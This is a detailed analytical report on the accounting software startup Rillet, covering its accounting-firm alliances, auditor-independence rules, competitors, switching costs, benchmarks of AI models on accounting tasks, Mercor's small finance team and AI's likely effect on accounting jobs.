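Rillet needs outside help to move many large customers. If one of its accountants handles four six-week migrations at a time, that accountant can finish about 35 a year, so adding 400 customers in a year takes roughly a dozen accountants. If larger companies take six months each, the same dozen could move only about 100 a year.

Accounting firms can supply more staff. Sacra's *Big Four Alliances De-risk Rillet Adoption* says one firm, Wiss, sells Rillet migrations along with help setting up revenue recognition and designing the close. Rillet has also announced alliances with EY and KPMG, two of the Big Four accounting firms. Their names also reassure finance chiefs, who will take the blame if the first close goes wrong.

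Rillet launched its alliance with EY earlier in 2026. O'Driscoll and colleagues say it combines Rillet's software with EY's expertise in finance operations, risk and controls. Malhotra says it brings AI tools into EY's audit practice, but this looks like a mistake, since Lichtenberg also says the alliance is for "finance transformation", which is consulting.

It's unclear how many accounting firms are Rillet partners. Sacra names EY, KPMG, RSM, Armanino and Wiss. Rillet claims that its partners include more than half of the 20 largest American accounting firms, as ranked by the trade publication Accounting Today, or at least 11. The Next Web lists KPMG and RSM in addition to those, although both are in the top 20.

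These counts also come without a definition of "partner", so they could include both firms with trained migration teams and firms that have only agreed to recommend the software. The Next Web listed RSM as a partner in August, but *RSM US, Rillet to support AI-driven finance modernisation* (Umesh, 2026) reported the partnership as news on September 22. The September agreement may have formalized or expanded an earlier one. Before hiring a partner, it would help a customer to ask how many Rillet migrations the firm has completed.

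### What auditors may not do

SEC rules stop accounting firms from selling Rillet to the listed companies they audit, which are among the companies most likely to trust them. An auditor is supposed to judge a company's accounts without having a stake in the result, so the SEC restricts the other work an audit firm can do for these clients and the business relationships it can have with them.

SEC rules bar an audit firm from having a direct business relationship with an audit client, or a material indirect one, except by providing professional services or buying the client's products as an ordinary consumer. Jointly marketing software is a direct relationship. Rillet is private, but to go public it would need an auditor that meets those rules. EY's alliance with Rillet would be a serious obstacle to EY taking that job.

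In 2004 an SEC judge barred EY from accepting new listed audit clients for six months because of its dealings with PeopleSoft, another maker of business software. EY had helped to sell and install PeopleSoft's products during the 1990s while auditing PeopleSoft's accounts.

Another rule bars an audit firm from designing or implementing a system that produces information significant to an audit client's financial statements, unless it's reasonable to conclude that the audit won't cover the results. A general ledger clearly falls under this ban, because the auditor would be checking the output of a system it had set up. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act contains a similar ban and also bars auditors from keeping an audit client's books.

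EY and KPMG can each install Rillet at listed companies that the other audits, but not at their own listed audit clients. EY can still audit a company that uses Rillet if someone else set it up. EY's auditors would have to test that ledger as carefully as any other, even though its consultants benefit from the software's reputation.

Private companies have more freedom to hire their auditor to install a ledger. The American Institute of CPAs, whose rules cover most private-company audits, lets an auditor install off-the-shelf software under certain conditions, as long as the client makes the management decisions. But the SEC's stricter rules can apply to the year before a company files to go public, so a company that plans to do so soon has reason to check the dates before it hires one firm to audit its books and install its software.

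### Rival ledgers and add-on tools

A company unhappy with its accounting software can replace the ledger, add tools to it, or wait for its current supplier to improve.

| Supplier | What the customer does | Funding or size |
|---|---|---|
| Rillet | Replaces the ledger | $208.5m raised, more than 600 customers |
| Campfire | Replaces the ledger | About $100m raised |
| DualEntry | Replaces the ledger | $90m Series A |
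| FloQast | Adds tools for the close | More than 3,000 accounting teams |
| BlackLine | Adds tools for the close and consolidation | Went public in 2016 |
| Numeric | Adds AI tools for the close and reporting | Venture-backed |
| NetSuite and Sage Intacct | Uses new features in its existing ledger | Part of Oracle and Sage |

Sacra sees Campfire as Rillet's closest startup rival. Campfire, founded in 2023, also sells a continuously updated ledger with automated revenue recognition and consolidation. Because the products are so similar, Sacra expects buyers to choose based on which company they trust with the migration, whether they can talk to existing customers, and how comfortable their auditors are. Rillet's larger customer base and its alliances should help with all three.

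DualEntry has less of a track record, but Sacra thinks the company's funding lets it subsidize product development and sales. DualEntry's *Rillet Alternatives (2026)* says NetSuite takes five to nine months and costs $75,000 to $175,000 or more to implement. It still recommends that companies consider NetSuite if they need inventory or purchasing in the same system, or if they plan to go public within 18 months and want NetSuite's record with auditors. This concession is credible because DualEntry would like to win those customers itself.

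Companies that use FloQast, BlackLine or Numeric can keep their existing ledger and avoid the migration. Tools like these typically copy balances from the ledger, compare them with bank statements and other records, and track who has finished which part of the close. This may be enough for a company whose main problem is a slow close. But the company keeps paying for its old ledger, and its accountants still have to fix any bad data in it.

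ICONIQ has backed this approach too. In April 2024, FloQast announced that ICONIQ's growth fund had led its $100 million round at a $1.6 billion valuation. So ICONIQ's investment in Rillet doesn't mean it expects every company to replace its ledger.

Other tools handle data before it reaches the ledger. Maxio manages complicated billing and revenue, so a company can add it to NetSuite and put off a full replacement. Maxio also works with Rillet, and Audit Friendly lists a joint presentation from December 2025 on connecting the two. The connection could help Rillet, since Audit Friendly also relays a secondhand report from a customer that billing is the product's weakest area.

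### Agents from the incumbents

The established suppliers can offer AI to customers who already keep their books with them. Oracle announced a Ledger Agent for its Fusion system in October 2025. It monitors account balances, explains changes and helps prepare adjusting entries, much as Aura does. NetSuite now promotes AI for monitoring the close and matching bank transactions, according to Sacra's *Incumbents Undermine Rillet's Migration Case*. Sage Intacct offers an assistant for the close and AI that explains why balances have changed.

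Intuit is trying to keep companies that outgrow QuickBooks. In 2024 it launched Intuit Enterprise Suite, which serves businesses with several subsidiaries, and in 2025 it added an accounting agent to QuickBooks. If the suite works well enough, Rillet could lose some of its easiest sales.

Incumbents can make switching less attractive without matching Rillet. Gartner (2026) predicts that AI built into cloud ERPs will make the financial close 30 percent faster by 2028, which would shorten a ten-day close to seven. Rillet says its customers save seven days per close. Even if that's right, a customer whose existing system had already saved three days would save only four more by switching.

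Customers can also connect outside AI models to some older ledgers. NetSuite and Sage Intacct both offer connections through the Model Context Protocol, the standard that links Claude to Rillet. Sage Intacct's connection can only read data, according to Audit Friendly, while Rillet's can also write it. That gives Rillet an advantage today, but Sage could add write access without its customers having to change ledgers.

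### Opening in London

Rillet opened in London in November 2026, according to Disrupts' *Rillet brings agentic ERP to UK after $100m raise and unicorn status*. In 2024 Specht favored starting in the United States because it was a bigger market with far fewer tax codes than the European Union. Britain is an easier next step than the whole EU because it is a single market with one value-added tax (VAT), which Sacra says Rillet already supports.

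Much of Rillet's revenue software should also carry over. The international standard, IFRS 15, uses the same five steps as ASC 606, and in 2026 Britain's standard for most private companies, FRS 102, adopted a similar model. Local filings may take more work. Audit Friendly found no published list of the countries whose required filings Rillet handles.

Rillet's American partnerships won't automatically help it in Britain. The big accounting networks consist of separate national firms, and the RSM agreement is with RSM US. In Britain, Rillet also faces Sage, a British company, and Xero, which is popular with small businesses there.

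### When a switch pays off

Rillet doesn't publish its subscription prices, but Audit Friendly cites a median contract of $28,500 a year, based on data from Vendr, a company that helps businesses buy software. At that price, 600 customers would bring in about $17 million, though a few large contracts could raise the total considerably. Small and medium-sized customers pay $15,000 to $60,000 for Sage Intacct, according to Vendr.

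Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for its current system and would pay Rillet $28,500, saving $31,500 a year. Rillet's implementation fee is $10,000. If three accountants each spend ten hours a week on the move for six weeks, at $60 an hour, their time would add $10,800. The company would recover the full $20,800 in about eight months. If it also had to pay for six unused months of its old contract, recovering the total would take about 19 months.

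A company that pays only $30,000 for its current system would save $1,500 a year on software. To recover its switching costs within a year, it would also have to save about 27 hours of staff time a month. That's plausible mainly for a team that still calculates revenue in spreadsheets.

The risk of a bad migration can change the answer. A 5 percent chance of the move going badly wrong and costing $200,000 in cleanup and a delayed audit would add $10,000 to the expected cost, as much as Rillet's fee. Rillet's standard contract generally limits its liability to three times the past year's fees, or $85,500 at the median price, so the customer would bear most of a $200,000 loss.

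Leaving Rillet also takes planning. The standard contract renews for a year at a time unless one side gives 60 days' notice. Once it ends, the customer has 30 days to ask for its data, normally as CSV files, after which Rillet may delete it. CSV files are plain tables, so a new supplier might have to rebuild the links between contracts, invoices and journal entries.

A safer option is to copy the records through Rillet's API, which connects it to other software, before the contract ends. The API allows 60 requests a minute, which Audit Friendly criticizes as low for moving data in bulk. But each request can return up to 100 records, so a customer could copy a million in just under three hours.

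## How well AI does accounting, and with how many staff

Whether a new ledger saves staff time depends partly on how much of the accounting its AI gets right. None of the tests described here includes Rillet. a16z measured how many entries at Rillet's customers post without a keystroke, but not how many of those entries are correct. Most public tests give general-purpose AI models a folder of business records and some basic tools. Aura probably relies on similar models, so the results are a rough guide to what it might do well or badly.

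### Errors that carry over

Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, built an early test called AccountingBench in 2025. It used a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that after the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of a human CPA's. Later in the year the gap grew to more than 15 percent, or about half a million dollars.

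Errors build up because each month starts from the previous month's closing balances. Suppose a customer pays a $5,000 invoice, but the model can't match the payment to the invoice and records it as a new sale. Cash is correct, so a comparison with the bank statement won't reveal the error. But revenue is $5,000 too high, and the invoice still looks unpaid. If this happens every month, revenue and accounts receivable will both be $60,000 too high by the end of the year.

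The model might then write off the old invoices as bad debts. This corrects receivables and total profit, but the accounts now show $60,000 of sales and $60,000 of losses, neither of which happened. The original mistake is also harder to find.

In Penrose's test, models sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then struggled to correct the errors. Lee adds in *AI In Accounting* that some couldn't close the books for even one month. They also tended to fall back on cash-basis accounting, which records income and costs only when money moves. Under that method, a company paid upfront for a $120,000 annual subscription would report the whole year's revenue in one month.

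Those models are badly out of date, but the main 2026 tests consist of separate tasks at a single month-end, so they don't show whether current models can keep one ledger accurate for a year.

### Half right on average

Mercor and the corporate card company Ramp built the most detailed of the newer tests. Mercor, a startup that hires experts as contractors to help AI companies train and test their models, is also Rillet's best-known customer.

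*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Each company is frozen at the end of a month and has its own accounts, spreadsheets and PDFs, some of which deliberately contradict each other. The model might have to reconcile two accounts, post a supplier's bills, explain a variance or calculate an accrual. Each task requires seven or eight files on average, and the model has to find them itself.

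Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped create the tasks. They wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each one, such as whether the answer gives the correct total. Another AI model grades the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the majority of three human graders on 97 percent of the criteria.

The researchers tested nine models and ran each task eight times:

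| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met, on average | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks fully solved at least once in eight attempts | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully solved in all eight attempts | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Ninety-three of the 160 tasks were not fully solved by any model on any attempt. But Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* says that at least one model earned some credit on more than 95 percent of tasks.

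The second and third rows differ so much because consistency is hard. A model with a 70 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt would almost certainly solve it at least once in eight attempts, but would solve it all eight times only 6 percent of the time. The last row matters most for a finance team, because if nobody can predict which month's accrual will be wrong, someone has to check every month's.

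The models would probably score higher on ordinary bookkeeping, because the researchers chose companies whose tasks three leading models had done badly on, and the models couldn't ask anyone questions. But the test leaves out consolidation, foreign currencies, tax and audits, which are part of the job at many of the larger companies Rillet wants as customers.

The July scores are also becoming outdated. The leaderboards in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* already include newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. But *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, also from Mercor, describes a set of 100 tasks, so scores on that set aren't directly comparable with those in the paper.

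### What the models get wrong

Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 poor attempts by the three best models according to what went wrong. Reasoning errors accounted for 79 percent of Claude Fable 5's failures, 75 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59 percent of Muse Spark's. None of the failures came from misusing a tool.

In one example, a law firm's books listed $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense. The fees should have been an asset, because the firm had paid them for a client and expected to recover them. Muse Spark compared the general ledger with the firm's separate list of client costs, found that both showed zero, and reported that they agreed. Both should have included the $23,500. The model had also failed to open the document showing that the firm could recover the fees.

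In another task, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. A controller who checked only the amount would have approved the release.

These results bear on Rillet's argument for putting agents inside the ledger and its emphasis on the "harness" around the model. When Benchek and colleagues reran eight of the models in a harness modeled on Ramp's internal one, average scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points, and only Grok 4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount. Failures to find information or follow instructions made up 17 to 36 percent of the failures they examined, which limits how much better access to data could help.

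Rillet's software could make a bigger difference than Ramp's harness did. The test left out Ramp's specialized accounting skills and any learning from past work, whereas Aura stores a company's policies and Rillet calculates revenue schedules with fixed rules. But on this evidence, the choice of model matters more than Rillet's marketing implies. Nearly every model also did worst on schedules and accruals, which Rillet promotes heavily.

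In *FinBalance* (2026), another benchmark, models often produced entries with the right account and amount but cited the wrong documents as evidence. An auditor following those citations would waste time. Lease accounting was especially difficult, with scores from 0 to 21 percent.

With spending limited to $50 a task, Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $32.36 per attempt in the APEX-Accounting test, while Muse Spark cost $5.25 and scored less than four points lower. A customer running 100 such tasks a month on Claude Fable 5 would run up about $38,800 a year in AI costs, more than the reported $28,500 price of a typical Rillet contract. Rillet therefore has a strong reason to use cheaper models wherever it can.

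### Junior accountants take the test

A score of 56 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports how 12 licensed CPAs did on simplified versions of the APEX-Accounting tasks. Barton calls them junior accountants, though they averaged five and a half years of experience. They worked through four month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right numbers and producing a table of results.

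| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | About 37% | 100% |
| Time per attempt | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
| Cost per criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score on all 20 of its attempts, while the best human result was about 90 percent. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models did so well on their own that there was no room for people to improve on them. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored close to zero on the same tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed the human average in the spring of 2025.

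The accountants' low average doesn't mean that CPAs get most of their work wrong. The original tasks were designed to trip up AI models, and they contain hidden requirements that affect later steps, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. When the tasks were written, a junior accountant was expected to score about 30 percent and a mid-level one 55 percent. Participants also had no colleagues to ask and lacked the knowledge of the company that would normally be a big part of an accountant's advantage.

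The sample is small too. A model that failed 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting 20 perfect results in a row. The 20 attempts also covered only four tasks, which makes them weaker evidence than 20 different tasks would be. Still, the gap is so large that current models very probably beat most accountants working alone on well-defined work with all the documents available.

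### Tests by accounting software companies

Other tests come from companies that sell accounting software. DualEntry, one of Rillet's rivals, tested 42 models and ranked Grok 4.5 first with 84.2 percent, according to its *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reported that the best score in an earlier round, with 19 models and 101 tasks, was 77.3 percent. ERP News wrote in April 2026 that models exceeded 90 percent accuracy on sorting transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse on more complex work such as closing the books.

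Even 90 percent accuracy could leave a company with 2,000 transactions a month up to 200 mistakes to find. Staff would have to review every transaction unless the software could flag a smaller set of doubtful ones, say 300, that included nearly all the mistakes.

Digits, another maker of AI accounting software, has reported a big change in how models compare with people. In 2025 it tested 19 models on 17,792 real transactions and found that none sorted more than 70 percent correctly, according to Public Accountant. More recently it gave 2,000 transactions from four businesses to AI models, outsourced accountants and its own product. The models beat the accountants, according to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*. Digits also says its own product has led all its benchmarks, a claim it has a commercial interest in making.

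*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download, worked from one quarter's records of a small British company. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes, using $2.73 of computing. Its net value-added tax figure was within 7 pence of the one on the company's real return, which people had prepared.

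But the people had done more of the work, searching mailboxes for invoices and working out what payments were for when the records didn't explain them. Kurkiewicz gave the model the invoices and notes about the unclear payments. In a normal company, somebody would still have to collect that information.

### What happens when accountants use AI

Field studies can capture the work that benchmarks leave out. The main one, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, appeared in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2026. They combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used one company's AI accounting software, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. About 10 percent of those surveyed used AI every day, and another 10 percent had never tried it.

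The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) quotes the working paper at length and dates the surveys to November 2024 and March 2025. Nine of the accountants worked for the researchers' partner firm and almost all the rest used its software, so they were probably more comfortable with new technology than accountants in general.

Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week. Heavy users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and checking quality. CFO Dive reports that AI users also billed more hours, so at least some of the time they saved went into paid work.

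AI users also finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner. The working paper describes this as closing "almost immediately after month-end", which is misleading. Accountants took 21.6 days on average, so a close that is 7.5 days faster still takes about two weeks. That is a big improvement, of roughly 35 percent, but far from Rillet's zero-day close.

The researchers also report that ledgers became 12 percent more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use. Extra accounts can make reports more informative, for example by separating hosting costs from office software, but they are weak evidence of better quality because they don't show that each bill is in the right account.

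Kopp told Lichtenberg that tasks that once took a person a full day now take a couple of minutes. His claim and the study's finding could both be true, because the study predates the latest models and such tasks may be only a small part of the week. But the hours saved across the whole job are a better guide to how many people to employ than the time saved on the task AI speeds up most.

### Did AI cause the difference?

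Most of these results compare people who use AI with people who don't, so AI may not explain the whole difference. An accountant with 31 clients has more reason to buy time-saving software than one with 20, so AI users could have more clients even if the software didn't help. A firm that adopts AI may also have a better controller or simpler clients, either of which would speed up its close.

Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge in the trial registration for *Human + AI in Accounting* that the firms in their field data had chosen to use AI, so other differences between firms might explain the results. They therefore planned an experiment with 100 accountants, using a coin flip to assign 50 to work with AI and 50 to work without it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in experience, ability and everything else, so a large difference in results would probably come from the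 AI.

In a pilot of the experiment, people with AI sorted transactions faster and more accurately. This is evidence that AI improves sorting, but not that it accounts for the 7.5 days or the 55 percent. Closing the books also involves waiting for bills and talking to colleagues, which a short sorting experiment can't reproduce.

More experienced accountants used AI more for simple sorting and less for accruals. According to Stanford GSB, junior staff were more likely to accept answers that the software had marked as uncertain, and they gained less from using it. This fits the concern that people often miss errors when they approve AI's work. It also suggests that a small team of experienced accountants could get more from Rillet than a larger team of beginners.

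There is little sign yet that AI has removed the drudgery from most finance departments. *Study Reveals Gap Between the AI Ambitions of Accounting Teams* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in August that manual work still burdens them, while pressure for faster and more reliable numbers keeps growing.

### Mercor's team of three

Rillet's favorite example is much more dramatic than anything in the field study. Lichtenberg, citing the company, reports that Mercor's finance team uses Rillet's agents to run a business "scaling past" $2 billion in annual recurring revenue with three people. This may be true, but both numbers are easy to misread.

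Mercor bills AI companies for experts' work and pays most of the money to the experts. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, a post about Mercor's payments system, company engineers Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) say that Mercor pays over 30,000 contractors a week. They put the total at more than $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. They also say that annualized revenue passed $1 billion earlier in 2026, so contractors were receiving up to about 73 percent of it.

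The $2 billion is therefore almost certainly a gross figure, before Mercor pays its contractors. If they still receive 73 percent, Mercor keeps about $540 million. That is still a lot for a finance team of three to manage, but it is closer to what a software company would report as revenue. The engineers also describe revenue as a "run rate", which usually means a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. A client that buys experts' time for one project hasn't necessarily signed up for another, so "recurring" overstates how certain future revenue is.

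Revenue is a poor measure of accounting work. A company that sends ten invoices of $10 million each has less to process than one that sends 100,000 invoices of $50. Mercor's clients are AI labs and other businesses, many of them presumably large. Most of Mercor's complexity is in paying tens of thousands of people in dozens of countries and currencies, and engineers handle much of that.

According to Brazeal and Shimozawa, Mercor's weekly payment run grew from a short script into a process that took engineers more than ten hours a week. The engineers checked amounts in databases, compared forecasts across payment providers and confirmed there was enough cash. At many companies, a treasury or accounts payable team would do this. Mercor's engineers have also built software for forecasting cash, approving large payments and recording who authorized each bonus.

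The main project of Mercor's engineers is a payments ledger, a permanent record of each amount from the time a contractor earns it until Mercor pays it. This is separate from a general ledger but would supply one with cleaner data. Without it, Rillet's agents would have to work with records that the engineers considered unreliable, so the engineers deserve some of the credit for keeping the finance team small.

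In May 2026, Mercor's accounting team was still spending "a significant time" before each billing cycle checking payment amounts against several sources by hand. Mercor may have automated this by August, when Rillet publicized the team of three. But the example shows that an accounting team can be small relative to its company's revenue and still do a lot of manual work.

TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries. Most of that spending is probably unrelated to accounting, but headcount alone is a poor measure of cost at a company that buys so much AI.

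### A fair comparison

Mercor went from nothing to $500 million of annualized revenue in 17 months, so it never had a traditional finance team for Rillet to shrink. ICONIQ's Seth Pierrepont says more broadly that Rillet has multibillion-dollar customers with finance teams "a tenth the traditional size". By that ratio, a traditional team at Mercor would have 30 people, but Pierrepont doesn't say what the comparison is based on.

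A better comparison would follow the same company through a change of ledger and count everyone who does finance work, including outside accountants and engineers. Suppose a company reports these numbers, in full-time jobs:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finance staff | 10 | 4 |
| Outside accountants | 0 | 2 |
| Engineers working on finance systems | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10.5 | 7.5 |

The finance team has shrunk by 60 percent, but total labor has fallen by only 29 percent. But if the company has doubled its number of transactions, labor per transaction has fallen by 64 percent. Counting all labor and adjusting for transaction volume could therefore make Rillet look worse or better than the headline figure, depending on how quickly the customer grew.

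The comparison should also include the cost of the software and of switching to it. It should measure quality too, such as how many entries needed correcting after the close, because a team can save time by checking less. The first few months are a bad period to measure, because staff are still learning the system and Rillet's own accountants are helping them.

If Rillet has a waiting list, it could produce much better evidence by comparing customers who have just switched with those who have signed but not yet moved. Both groups chose Rillet, so they should be more alike than Rillet's customers and other companies are. If the new users close their books five days sooner than those still waiting, Rillet's software probably accounts for most of the difference. Assigning places in the queue at random would make the evidence stronger still.

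### Fewer people, no lost jobs?

Kopp says Rillet is not "coming after jobs" and describes AI as a helper for accountants. But The Next Web points out that he also praises "lean, impactful finance teams", and Pierrepont's boast about teams a tenth the usual size is even harder to reconcile with Kopp's reassurance.

If a fast-growing startup hires three finance staff where it would once have hired 30, nobody loses a job, but 27 fewer jobs are created. An established company that switches to Rillet from an older system already employs its accountants, so it has to find them other work, let the team shrink as people leave, or lay some off. More of Rillet's customers will face that choice as it wins more large companies.

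If each accountant could serve 55 percent more clients, the existing clients would need about 35 percent fewer accountants, and demand would have to grow by 55 percent to keep everyone employed. Some growth is plausible, because small companies that can't afford a good accountant might hire one at a lower price. But each company needs only one set of books, so demand for bookkeeping is unlikely to grow that much. Most new work would have to come from advice and analysis.

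Kopp also argues that AI can fill a shortage of accountants. He wrote that the United States has 340,000 fewer than five years ago, according to The Next Web. Official employment estimates make this hard to believe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of accountants and auditors at about 1.45 million in 2021 and 1.58 million in 2024. To fall 340,000 below the 2021 figure, the profession would have had to lose about 470,000 jobs, or 30 percent, in roughly two years. The Bureau's methods make its estimates unreliable for small year-to-year changes, but not for changes of that size.

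The number may date from 2022, when the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 300,000 accountants and auditors had left their jobs in two years. That figure probably comes from the government's survey of households, which asks people what work they do and gives less precise estimates for single occupations. Even if it is right, most of the drop happened before AI agents could do much accounting and before the five years Kopp is talking about.

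The evidence for a decline in graduates is stronger. The American Institute of CPAs counted about 55,000 new bachelor's and master's degrees in accounting in the 2023–24 academic year, 6.6 percent fewer than the year before. But the National Student Clearinghouse found 12 percent more undergraduates studying accounting in spring 2025 than a year earlier, and many of them won't graduate until 2027 or later.

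Kopp says people leave accounting because the work is drudgery. Pay is another likely reason. The Bureau's median pay for accountants and auditors rose 14 percent between 2019 and 2024, from $71,550 to $81,680, while consumer prices rose about 23 percent. The typical accountant's real pay therefore fell by about 7 percent. Employers desperate for accountants would normally have raised pay faster.

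In 2025, the Bureau projected that employment would grow 5 percent over the following decade, with about 124,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupations. If AI reduces hiring, it will probably affect beginners first, because common junior tasks include searching files and entering data, which the models already do well. But the field study found that experienced accountants were most likely to step in when the AI's confidence was low. Companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually have fewer people with that experience. One question the research leaves open, according to MIT Sloan, is how to prepare accountants who have never worked without AI.
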